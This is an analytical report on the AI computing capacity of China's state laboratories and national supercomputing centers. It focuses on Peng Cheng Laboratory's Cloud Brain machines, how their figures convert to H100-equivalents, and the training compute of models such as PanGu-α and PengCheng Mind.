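# AI computing power held by China's state laboratories and national supercomputing centers

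## Who the state holders are and how their computing power is measured

China's state laboratories and national supercomputing centers are public research institutions that own some of the country's best-known computers. The laboratories, which include Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, are young, and their computing work focuses on artificial intelligence. The supercomputing centers, most of which are older, hold a title from the Ministry of Science and Technology and mainly serve researchers and industry, traditionally with simulations of subjects such as weather and new materials. Both now report large amounts of computing power for AI. It is hard to tell from the headline figures whether any of it could train a leading general-purpose model, because the same unit can stand for several different quantities.

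### The state laboratories

The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Shenzhen's science commission published the design tender for the laboratory's campus in 2019 (深圳市科技创新委员会, *国际招标公告*, 2019). The computer scientist Gao Wen was still the laboratory's director in September 2026, when 孙 and 郑 (2026), in *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*, reported a speech in which Gao called for a national base of AI research infrastructure that would join computing clusters, scientific data and automated laboratories. The US Commerce Department has put the laboratory on its Entity List, so exports to it need a license, which directly affects which chips it can buy.

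The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and the internet company Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017. The provincial government's founding notice, 浙江省人民政府's *关于成立之江实验室的通知* (2017), describes a "mixed ownership" institution that the three finance jointly, with a director who answers to a council. A 2020 recruitment notice from 之江实验室 (the laboratory's Chinese name) advertised a special allocation of 10 billion yuan, roughly 1.4 billion dollars, from the provincial budget.

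The province also picks the leadership. In July 2023 it named Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, as director of the laboratory, which then had a staff of 2,200 (Yicai Global, *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director*). He was still director in September 2026, when 丁, 祝 and 吕 (2026) published an interview, *下一个十年，杭州技术创新的锚点是科学数据*. The laboratory's Communist Party secretary, Tong Guili, told *Science and Technology Daily* that the reorganization under way since 2023 had to settle what the institution is for. The laboratory chose to concentrate on computing for AI and on "AI plus science", the use of AI models in research (江, 2026, *改革进行时丨之江实验室的“二次创业”*).

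"State laboratory" is a looser term than "national laboratory", which is a formal status in China. The 2017 notice made winning that status one of Zhejiang Lab's goals. It had not done so nine years later, according to *飞来峰丨从“参与者”到“引领者”* (吴, 2026), a commentary by someone who helped plan the laboratory. Wu also points out that the laboratory belongs neither to the Chinese Academy of Sciences nor to the education ministry's universities. It counts as a state holder here because the province leads it and provides much of its funding.

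### The national supercomputing centers

China's science ministry decides which supercomputing centers are "national." It approved the center in Tianjin in May 2009, and others followed in Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi. Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019) lists these six. The seventh, Zhengzhou, shows the procedure. The ministry approved its construction in April 2019. After the center was built, the ministry inspected it, accepted it and added it to the national series, according to Zhengzhou University's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved* (2021). Centers in Kunshan and Chengdu have since received the title.

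A good share of the cost and control of the centers is local, as it is with the laboratories. The ministry's title does not make the ministry the sole owner, or even the main one. Zhengzhou University did most of the work to build the Zhengzhou center. The province, the city, the National University of Defense Technology and Sun Yat-sen University founded the Guangzhou center with the ministry's support, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center*.

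Shenzhen has both a state laboratory and a national supercomputing center, and the two are sometimes confused. Peng Cheng Laboratory owns the Cloud Brain computers, while the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, a separate institution, owns a machine called LineShine. The center is also called the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which the high-performance computing specialist Glenn Lockwood identifies as its cloud services arm.

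Several other owners appear in the same news reports and should be distinguished from the state laboratories and national supercomputing centers. Chinese cities and telecom operators have financed many "intelligent computing centers", the Chinese term for data centers equipped for AI. The telecom operators are state companies, but they sell computing commercially and on their own account. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report on AI computing services by the government think tank CAICT (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 中国信息通信研究院), classes the clouds of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom as state capital and those of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as private. Foreign estimates often don't separate these owners. For example, the "China" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a widely used database from an American research group, covers official purchases by every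 buyer in mainland China and does not indicate government ownership.

### Why a supercomputer is not an AI cluster

Computer speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A PFLOPS, which Chinese reports often shorten to "P", is a million billion operations per second. An EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS. Neither unit specifies how precise the numbers are, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting reported figures.

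A 64-bit floating-point number (FP64) carries about 16 significant decimal digits, while a 16-bit one (FP16) carries only about three. A weather simulation feeds the result of each small time step into the next, so rounding errors accumulate, and scientists mostly insist on FP64. AI training tolerates much more rounding because each step adjusts the model's parameters using a rough estimate from a small sample of the data, and a little rounding error added to that estimate does limited harm. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) assigns FP64 to scientific calculation and FP16 to deep learning. Many accelerators also work with 8-bit numbers (FP8, or INT8 for whole numbers), mostly to run trained models, though some developers now train with FP8.

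Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the gain is especially large for AI accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend. According to Nvidia's specifications, the fastest version of the H100 reaches about 67 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 989 trillion in FP16, nearly fifteen times as many. A conventional processor that doubles its speed each time the numbers halve in length would be only four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64.

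A chip can reach its peak speed only if its memory supplies data fast enough. The H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it must perform about 295 operations per byte to keep its 16-bit units busy. Multiplying large matrices makes this possible because each number is used many times. Other steps in a neural network reuse data much less, so memory speed limits them. A machine with a high peak speed but slow memory may therefore spend much of a training run waiting for data.

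The links between chips matter for a similar reason. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread it over thousands, which must combine their results at every step before any can continue. Many simulations demand less of the links because a chip that handles one patch of atmosphere, for example, exchanges data mostly with the chips handling neighboring patches. AI clusters use remote direct memory access, in which one computer reads another's memory without involving the operating system. Some also join many accelerators into a "supernode", with links fast enough for software to treat them as one machine.

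The two designs overlap. Nebulae, the Shenzhen center's first supercomputer, already contained Nvidia GPUs when the center opened in 2011. A good supercomputer also needs fast links. Some work in AI for science needs FP64 arithmetic for the simulation and shorter formats for the model that learns from it.

### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year. Its test, High Performance Linpack, has the machine solve a dense system of *n* linear equations with *n* unknowns in FP64. The standard method takes about two-thirds of *n*³ operations, so dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. The list reports this measured speed next to the theoretical peak. When Tianhe-2 took first place in 2013, before its move to the Guangzhou center, it had a peak of 54.9 PFLOPS and sustained 33.86, according to 广州日报's *全球最快超级计算机落户广州* (2013). Its measured speed was about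 62 percent of its peak.

A high rank shows that a machine exists, that its parts can work together, and that it ran long enough to finish a huge calculation, but the ranking doesn't measure 16-bit speed. If two machines had the same FP64 speed, one made of H100s and the other of the conventional processors described above, the ranking would show them as equals even though the first has nearly four times the peak 16-bit speed of the second. Owners also choose whether to submit a machine, so a company with an enormous AI cluster can be absent from the ranking.

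In June 2026, LineShine took first place in the TOP500 and Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain III led the IO500, as 人民网's *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研* (2026) reported. The IO500 ranks storage systems. Both systems are in Shenzhen, and neither ranking tests AI training.

Some in China's supercomputing field have become dissatisfied with rankings. *超算互联网白皮书* (2024), a white paper from 超算互联网联合体, the consortium behind a national network of supercomputers, notes in its preface that Chinese-developed machines have topped the TOP500 eleven times. It then argues that the country should aim to lead in what people achieve with the machines.

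### The H100-equivalent

To compare machines with different chips, analysts convert their speeds into H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. For a machine with 1,000 PFLOPS at FP16, the sum is

1,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS per H100 ≈ 1,011 H100-equivalents.

Both speeds have to be "dense" figures. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. Dividing one kind of figure by the other makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

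Epoch AI does the conversion at 8 bits. It divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is about 1.979 PFLOPS, and multiplies by the number of chips. Where a chip has no 8-bit mode, its 16-bit speed goes into the calculation instead. For most modern accelerators the choice makes little difference, because they double their speed at 8 bits just as the H100 does. For older or unusual chips it can halve the answer:

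| What "1,000P" refers to | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed, compared at 16 bits | 1,000 ÷ 0.989 | about 1,011 |
| FP16 speed, chips twice as fast at 8 bits, compared at 8 bits | 2,000 ÷ 1.979 | about 1,011 |
| FP16 speed, chips with no 8-bit mode, compared at 8 bits | 1,000 ÷ 1.979 | about 505 |
| 8-bit speed | 1,000 ÷ 1.979 | about 505 |

An FP64 figure does not belong in this table, because nobody can work out the 16-bit performance of a machine with 1,000 PFLOPS of FP64 without knowing which chip it uses.

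Even a correct conversion to H100 equivalents measures only peak speed. It leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software, which is often less mature for Chinese chips than for Nvidia's. A training run's actual speed is the peak multiplied by utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. If two clusters both count as 1,011 H100s but one reaches 40 percent utilization and the other 20, the second takes twice as long to train the same model. H100 equivalents are still the best available measure for comparing owners, as long as they are read as an upper limit.

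### Three warnings about the published figures

Shenzhen has a city platform that matches users with computers. The 2026 report by CAICT (中国信息通信研究院) credits the platform with more than 17,000P of AI computing power but doesn't give the number format. That is about 17,200 H100-equivalents if the figure is dense FP16, or about 8,600 if it is 8-bit.

The number format is often missing, and sometimes the speed is too. 江's report describes the cluster that Zhejiang Lab's computing department built in 203 days only as a "ten-thousand-card" machine and does not name the card. Official totals convert everything to one format, so they no longer match the machines' own specifications. The 2021 CAICT white paper equates one EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, or 200 PFLOPS each, but the machine's FP64 peak is about 100 PFLOPS. The white paper's figure is twice as high, as one would expect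 from its practice of converting supercomputers to 32-bit speed.

Planned capacity can be mistaken for installed capacity. For the Shenzhen platform, the report gives 17,000P and also 40,000P, but the larger figure is still described as expected by the end of 2025, even though the report is dated April 2026. Quoting it as installed capacity would more than double the platform's size. Delays add to the risk of error. When the ministry approved the Zhengzhou center, Dou (2019) reported in *Zhengzhou to Build China's Seventh Supercomputer Hub* a planned peak of 100 PFLOPS and completion in the first half of 2020. The university announced the ministry's acceptance in February 2021. In Shenzhen, by Lockwood's dates, construction on LineShine's site started in November 2022 and the machine first powered up three years later, in December 2025. Even after chips are delivered, Epoch AI allows weeks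 or months before they are in operation.

Finally, a platform's computing power may include machines it does not own. Shenzhen's 17,000P is spread over more than 130 pools of computers around the country, and one start-up used the platform to train a model on machines in Guizhou, an inland province. The same caution applies to the National Supercomputing Internet, a ministry-backed network that opened in April 2024 to ease the mismatch between supply and demand, according to Xinhua's *National Supercomputing Network Launched in Tianjin* (2024). Adding the network's total to the totals of the centers connected to it would count the same chips twice.

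Epoch AI credits chips to the company that owns them, even when an AI developer rents them all. By that rule, Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain counts as state-held, although MERICS notes that the laboratory has helped both Huawei and Baidu train language models.

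## Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain I and II and the models trained on them

Cloud Brain II, the Peng Cheng Laboratory computer on which Huawei and Baidu trained language models, runs on Huawei chips, while its predecessor, Cloud Brain I, used American ones. Gao Wen dates Cloud Brain I to 2019 and puts it at 120 PFLOPS with Nvidia chips, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*, which summarizes a report in the business magazine Caixin. 南方日报's *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026) instead gives 100 PFLOPS in 2018, the year the laboratory was founded. If the chips were V100s, Nvidia's leading data-center accelerator at the time, 120 PFLOPS of 16-bit speed would require 960 of them, or about 121 H100-equivalents.

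### From 100 to 1,000 PFLOPS

The laboratory and Huawei launched the first phase of Cloud Brain II, which also had 100 PFLOPS, on November 29, 2019. Global Times' *Huawei and PCL jointly push AI one step further* (2019) reported a plan to reach 1,000 PFLOPS in 2020, and the project met that target on time. In September 2020 the project took over 3,011 square meters in an industrial park in Shenzhen's Nanshan district, where the laboratory intended to install four of Huawei's Atlas 900 clusters, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). Trial operation began that October.

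The finished machine has 4,096 Ascend 910 accelerators, each with a theoretical 16-bit peak of 256 trillion operations per second. Together they reach 1,049 PFLOPS, which is consistent with the headline figure. Both the Ascend 910 and the H100 are twice as fast at 8 bits, so Cloud Brain II comes to about 1,060 H100-equivalents in either format. Its 2,048 conventional processors add only about one PFLOPS in total, going by the minimum speed in Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020), so nearly all of the machine's speed comes from its AI chips.

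The laboratory and Huawei also changed the standard layout of the servers and the network. As Gao explained in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides for a United Nations event on AI, each server went from two x86 processors to four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors, because the eight accelerators in a server need ordinary processors to prepare their data. The engineers replaced two data links of 25 gigabits per second with two of 100. They also raised the network's "convergence ratio", the share of the servers' maximum combined traffic that the upper layer of switches can carry, from 0.5 to 1.0. All 512 servers can therefore send data at full speed at the same time, which suits AI training because the servers constantly exchange results.

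Huawei supplied most of the computer's parts, including the accelerators, the processors and the Atlas 900 clusters. Global Times describes the laboratory's share only as developing "Cloud Brain technologies". The software was also largely Huawei's. The team behind the best-known model trained on the computer wrote it in MindSpore, Huawei's AI framework, and ran the jobs on ModelArts, a Huawei platform. The laboratory owns and operates the computer, worked on the system design, and joined Huawei and Tsinghua University in the storage test that put the computer first in the IO500 in November 2020.

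Gao's slides include June 2021 times from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a fixed model to a fixed accuracy. With 1,024 chips, Cloud Brain II trained an image classifier in 0.65 minutes, against 0.58 for the same number of Nvidia A100s. The Ascend system reached 89 percent of the Nvidia system's speed with 82 percent of its peak computing power, which is a strong result. In a language test with 256 chips, Cloud Brain II took 2.69 minutes and Nvidia's A100s took 3.36, but the Nvidia time comes from an earlier round of the benchmark. Both test models are small enough to fit on a single chip, so the results don't show how well the machine would train a model that has to be split across hundreds of chips.

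### PanGu-α

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, April 2021) describes language models developed by a team from Huawei, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory. The largest had 207 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. Storing its parameters took about 750 gigabytes, too much for a single accelerator, which had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory.

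The team divided the work according to the speed of the links between chips. The eight chips in a server, which had the fastest links, shared four of the model's 64 layers, so the 16 servers in a rack held one complete copy. Sixteen racks each trained a copy on different text and combined the resulting adjustments. The team left this exchange to the links between racks, which were the slowest, because it could overlap with other work. The 16 racks contained 2,048 chips, half of Cloud Brain II. Midway through the run, the team dropped to 1,024 chips to free the rest for other experiments.

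Estimating the computation requires the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the software works out how to adjust it. The total is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

PanGu-α's token count is in doubt. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), a paper from the Chinese server maker Inspur, puts PanGu-α's training at 796.3 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is one PFLOPS sustained for a day. The paper counts eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, because the training software repeats part of the calculation to save memory. Its figure implies about 42 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10²² operations by the formula above.

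Two tables in Zeng and colleagues' paper could support a much larger number, but the lower estimate is probably right. One table lists how often the run went through each part of the data, and its entries add up to about 318 billion tokens, but they don't fit the mixing proportions printed beside them. The other lists two phases of 130,000 steps each alongside the numbers 2,048 and 1,024. If these were batch sizes, the total would be 409 billion tokens, but they are more likely chip counts, since they exactly match the number of chips used in each phase. The lower estimate is also more consistent with the team's remark that its models were "still under-trained". It could still be off by up to a factor of ten.

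Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's DeepMind, took 5.46 × 10²³ in 2021, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On the lower estimate, PanGu-α used about a sixth of GPT-3's computation and a tenth of Gopher's. Even with 409 billion tokens, it would have used slightly less than Gopher. Inspur's 245-billion-parameter model used about five times as much computation as PanGu-α by Inspur's count, so the laboratory's training run was not the largest in China that year.

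Machine time is a more plausible constraint on the training than hardware or data. Cloud Brain II was a shared research facility, and the largest job on it lost half its chips partway through. The hardware was powerful enough. At a cautious 30 percent utilization, all 4,096 chips together could have done GPT-3's entire training computation in under 12 days. The team also had enough data, having prepared about 258 billion tokens of text, most of it Chinese.

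The published results are also more limited than the parameter count suggests. Zeng and colleagues used the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters for their main comparison on Chinese language tasks. For the largest version, they published writing samples and a measure of how well it predicted unseen text, on which it beat the two smaller versions.

### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan followed in December 2021 with 260 billion parameters. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) called it the largest Chinese "dense" model so far, meaning one that uses every parameter to process every token. It was close to Gopher in size, but Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had reached 530 billion parameters two months earlier.

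Baidu trained Titan partly on the laboratory's Ascend chips and partly on its own V100s, but how it divided the training between them is unclear. The Ascend chips were strong at large 16-bit calculations but lost time starting many small ones, and Titan had several small layers at its end. Dividing the layers among the chips as on the Nvidia cluster left most chips waiting for those small layers. After engineers rebalanced the layers, throughput more than doubled with 22 percent more chips.

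The run reached 91.7 percent "weak scalability" on up to 1,920 Ascend chips, meaning that when the team went from 480 chips to 1,920 and enlarged the workload in proportion, each chip kept 91.7 percent of its earlier speed. This doesn't measure utilization, since a cluster could score 100 percent and still run every chip at a tenth of its peak. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (2021), a companion paper on Baidu's AI framework, reports utilization of almost 49 percent for a different model on 512 V100s. For the runs at Peng Cheng, the engineers reported relative gains instead. The companion paper's acknowledgments name Cloud Brain II as the machine used there.

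Any estimate of Titan's training computation has to use another model's token count. Baidu trained the earlier 10-billion-parameter version on 375 billion tokens, according to *ERNIE 3.0* (2021). If Titan was eventually trained on as many, its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than Gopher's. But Sun and colleagues wrote that Titan was "still in training" and had not yet been trained enough, so the model they tested had used less computation, some of it on Baidu's chips.

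In 2021, the laboratory's computer was used to help train models close to the largest of the day by parameter count, the figure developers usually advertised at the time. Parameter count soon became a much less useful measure. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with only 70 billion parameters, on 1.34 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher with about as much training computation.

### PengCheng Mind

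The laboratory's next model, PengCheng Mind (2023), builds on PanGu-α and is almost the same size, with 201.1 billion parameters, but was trained on far more text. Peng Cheng Laboratory (鹏城实验室) reported on its project page that training was continuing and had so far covered 1.5 trillion tokens. That is about 36 times the likely figure for PanGu-α.

The training settings on Peng Cheng Laboratory's code platform show 48 copies of the model, each split into 18 stages of four chips, or 3,456 Ascend 910A chips in total. The laboratory also saved the model in 3,456 pieces. It described the hardware only as part of China Computing Net, its plan for linking AI computing centers so that they can be used like a utility. But a job of that size on that chip fits Cloud Brain II, where it would have occupied 84 percent of the accelerators. This is the clearest case of the laboratory giving most of the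 machine to one model.

By the formula, training PengCheng Mind on 1.5 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times GPT-3's total. The chips would have needed 24 days at peak speed, or about eleven weeks at 30 percent utilization. Google's PaLM had already used more in 2022, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, used about 2.2 × 10²⁵, roughly twelve times PengCheng Mind's total, but rates that estimate as low-precision.

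| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Ascend chips | Estimated operations | A leading run of the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (2021) | 207 billion | probably about 42 billion | 2,048, then 1,024 | 5 × 10²², at most 5 × 10²³ | Gopher, 5.5 × 10²³ |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (2021) | 260 billion | 375 billion, if like its predecessor | up to 1,920, plus Baidu's V100s | 5.9 × 10²³ on that assumption | Gopher, 5.5 × 10²³ |
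| PengCheng Mind (2023) | 201 billion | 1.5 trillion and continuing | 3,456 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 Turbo, 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

The laboratory's largest training run grew perhaps 35-fold in two years on the same computer, but the gap with the leaders stayed at roughly tenfold because they were buying new machines.

### What became of the models

Huawei kept the Pangu name. In March 2023 it announced PanGu-Σ, which has 1.085 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 300 billion tokens, according to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024). The model is "sparse", meaning each token uses only some of the parameters, so its size is not comparable with PanGu-α's. Epoch AI estimates that training the later Pangu Ultra took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about six times as many as PengCheng Mind. By 2025 Pangu was a commercial product line, and Verdict reported that Huawei Cloud had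 released a 718-billion-parameter version for industries such as manufacturing and agriculture. Baidu likewise kept ERNIE as its own brand.

The laboratory kept mostly research and open-source work. Its code platform, OpenI, lists an enhanced version of PanGu-α that follows instructions better, and compressed versions that run on one chip instead of eight. Sources disagree on how open the original was. Gao's slides present PanGu-α as the first such model with its code, parameters and training text all open, and the table beside that claim includes the 200-billion-parameter version. But *Psy-LLM* (2023), which used PanGu for a counseling chatbot, describes that version as not open source. For PengCheng Mind, the laboratory published the code and asked people who wanted to try the model to apply.

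Neither PanGu-α nor PengCheng Mind became a widely used product, though that was not really the purpose. The laboratory wrote that it wanted PengCheng Mind to be a "seed application" that would draw universities and companies to Chinese hardware and software. It also had to attract its own researchers to Cloud Brain II, and held at least two internal contests to do so.

南方日报 reports that the laboratory opens 70 percent of Cloud Brain II's computing time to outside users and that the machine has supported the training of nearly 1,000 Chinese AI models. As a rough estimate, Cloud Brain II would have performed about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations if it had run continuously from October 2020 to July 2026 at 30 percent utilization. Seventy percent of that, divided among 1,000 models, is an average of about 4 × 10²² operations each, less than the low estimate for PanGu-α. A few models may have used much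 more, which would leave less for the rest. Sharing the machine this way is useful to researchers, but it is very different from devoting a cluster to one general-purpose model for months.

### The 2026 award and the clusters built on the pattern

On July 8, 2026, the Cloud Brain project won a first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award, one of China's highest scientific honors. The project's full title covers both a large computing system with Chinese chips and its "industrialization", and the winners accordingly include companies as well as research institutions. *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓* (丰, 黎 and colleagues, 2026) lists among the winners the laboratory, Peking University, Tsinghua University, Huawei, the speech-technology company iFLYTEK and the three big telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

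熊 (2026), in *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新*, credits the prize-winning project with leading the construction of 25 AI computing centers, including those in Beijing and Wuhan, and with making its design the dominant one for Chinese AI clusters. The article also says that iFLYTEK, China Mobile and others have built more than ten Ascend clusters of 10,000 cards each, and that shipments of the chips have passed one million. It says the project supports more than half of China's large models, including iFLYTEK's Spark and China Mobile's Jiutian. 钟 (2026), in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！*, puts the number of supported models at over a thousand.

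The team won a prize for these achievements, so it had a strong incentive to count generously. "Support" can mean anything from a full training run to the use of some of the project's software. The million chips are Huawei's sales. Cloud Brain II showed that several thousand Ascend chips could work together on one model, which nobody else in China had done at that scale, and this surely reassured later buyers. But US export controls have restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, which gave those buyers a strong reason to choose Huawei regardless of what Peng Cheng had built. The totals don't show how much of the growth the project caused.

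Of the systems in the award claims, the laboratory owns only Cloud Brain II, which has 4,096 accelerators, or about 0.4 percent of the million chips shipped. The ten or more clusters at iFLYTEK, China Mobile and elsewhere would hold over 100,000, about 25 times as many, and belong to the companies that built them. 熊 credits the project with leading the way for the 25 city centers but does not claim that it owns them. Nor does the laboratory own the other clusters on China Computing Net. That network uses Cloud Brain II as its main hub and had connected more than 40 clusters in over 20 cities by mid-2026, according to 南方日报.

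Large training runs on Ascend chips have also moved to companies. In November 2026, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) described the pretraining of a 285-billion-parameter model in China Telecom's TeleChat series on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. That is twice as many accelerators as Cloud Brain II has, and each is newer and faster. Cloud Brain III, the laboratory's successor to its aging machine, has the same type of chip.

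## Cloud Brain III, from the 2023 announcement to trial operation in 2026

Gao Wen announced Cloud Brain III on November 3, 2023, at an AI forum at Peking University. The machine was to use Huawei's new Ascend 910C accelerator and have up to 16,000 PFLOPS. Gao said it would "probably" be the largest AI computing platform in the world, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). China Economic Review reported that the laboratory expected to open it in late 2024 or early 2025. The first 10,000 PFLOPS began trial operation in October 2026, more than a year and a half late.

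### A national facility, still under construction

Cloud Brain III is the only facility in Shenzhen on the list of major national science infrastructure in the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021 to 2025), according to 第一财经's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026). In China this category consists mostly of large shared research instruments such as telescopes and particle accelerators. The city's planning commission (深圳市发展和改革委员会) also includes the project in *深圳市2026年重大项目清单*, its list of major projects for 2026, alongside an X-ray laser and a brain research facility. The commission lists it as the "Peng Cheng Cloud Brain" network intelligence facility, without a "III", but Cloud Brain II was finished in 2020, so the entry almost certainly refers to its successor. The commission calls the owner Peng Cheng *National* Laboratory, and Zhejiang Lab does not yet have that formal national status.

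A separate entry on the same list covers the building work, which the laboratory shares with the company developing Guangming Science City, a research district in northwest Shenzhen. The entry suggests that there is a new site there and that construction was still going on a year after the planned opening, which may explain some of the delay. Chip supply may explain more of it. Huawei began shipping the 910C in large numbers only in 2025, so a machine of this size could hardly have opened on the original schedule. Neither the laboratory's partners nor the 2026 press reports give a reason.

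The source for the 10,000 PFLOPS in trial operation is weaker than the source for the planned total of 16,000 PFLOPS. The planned total comes from the Shenzhen government's official news account, and 第一财经 repeated it in June 2026. The trial figure comes from *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), a short item that 睿思网, a news site on infrastructure and property, posted on a financial portal. The item links the launch to a conference on computing networks in Shenzhen on October 15 and 16, and describes the project as entering a phase of "building while operating". It is specific and fits what was known of the project in June, so it is probably right. But 10,000 PFLOPS is a stated peak, and nobody has published a measured speed for the accelerators. The other 6,000 PFLOPS are still planned.

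Cloud Brain III did not become the world's largest AI platform. By late 2024, Elon Musk's xAI was running a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, about six times Cloud Brain III's full planned size. Beijing's public computing platform passed 10,000P in March 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). Shenzhen launched a separate 14,000P cluster on March 26, 2026, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*.

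By June 2026 the city was making a much narrower claim, that Cloud Brain III would on completion be China's largest single "big science facility" for research on trillion-parameter models. Commercial clusters are not big science facilities, so the claim can be true even if several of them are larger.

### Which chips, and how many

Gao's announcement is still the main evidence that the machine uses the 910C. 睿思网 describes the computing power only as "domestic". But the 910C is the most likely chip for the part now running, because Huawei also supplied the storage, so the partnership has clearly continued, and Huawei's next generation of chips came too late. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reported that Huawei first publicly displayed a working Ascend 950 system in July 2026, three months before the trial began. The laboratory could still use newer chips for the remaining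 6,000 PFLOPS.

None of the announcements gives the number format. FP16 is the best guess, because Gao presented the 16,000 PFLOPS alongside the speeds of the two earlier machines, and the figure for Cloud Brain II is certainly FP16. If the format is FP16, the trial capacity is nearly ten times that of Cloud Brain II.

Huawei has published 16-bit speeds of between 752 and 800 trillion operations per second for the 910C. Dividing the machine's speed by the chip's gives a likely number of chips. For the part in trial operation, this is

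10,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.8 PFLOPS per chip = 12,500 chips,

or about 13,300 with the lower speed. These counts are inferences, and they depend on both the chip and the number format.

| Capacity | Status in late 2026 | H100-equivalents if FP16 | H100-equivalents if 8-bit | Inferred number of 910Cs if FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 PFLOPS | in trial operation | about 10,100 | about 5,050 | 12,500 to 13,300 |
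| 16,000 PFLOPS | planned total, including the 10,000 | about 16,200 | about 8,100 | 20,000 to 21,300 |

If the figures are 8-bit, the chip counts also halve. The other Shenzhen cluster gives a reason to consider this possibility. DIGITIMES Asia describes it as a 10,000-card cluster with 14,000P. Exactly 10,000 cards would provide 1.4 PFLOPS each, far above the 910C's 16-bit speed and close to its 8-bit speed. But "10,000-card" is often only a size class. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) uses it for the new 11,000P phase alone, which would mean 1.1 PFLOPS per card. Neither article names the chip, so the comparison can't show which format Cloud Brain III's figures use.

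Future chip counts could be ambiguous because each 910C contains two processor dies in one package, and some software treats each die as a separate device. A count of 25,000 "devices" could therefore describe the same machine as a count of 12,500 chips.

### What is known of the supernode design

According to 睿思网, the machine uses a new domestic supernode architecture that overcomes bottlenecks in moving data. On Cloud Brain II, the fastest links connected only the eight accelerators within each server, and the PanGu-α team had to plan around this limit. A supernode extends such links to hundreds of accelerators across many servers, so engineers can split a model into smaller pieces before communication slows it down.

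The benefit is easiest to see with a trillion-parameter model. Training software commonly keeps about 14 bytes for every parameter: two for the 16-bit value used in calculations, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages used to adjust it. A trillion parameters therefore need about 14 terabytes. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has about one terabyte. The model has to be spread over at least 14 such servers, and intermediate results take up more memory. Huawei's commercial supernode, the CloudMatrix384, has 384 of these chips and about 49 terabytes of memory, so the whole model fits inside the fast network.

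Fast links help even more with sparse models. Each token needs parameters from a different set of chips, so almost every chip has to exchange data with almost every other.

Neither the number of accelerators in each of Cloud Brain III's supernodes nor the speed of the links is public. If the laboratory uses the CloudMatrix384, the trial capacity would need about 33 to 35 of them and the finished machine 52 to 55. But Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) announced an upgrade of the CloudMatrix design from 384 cards to 8,192.

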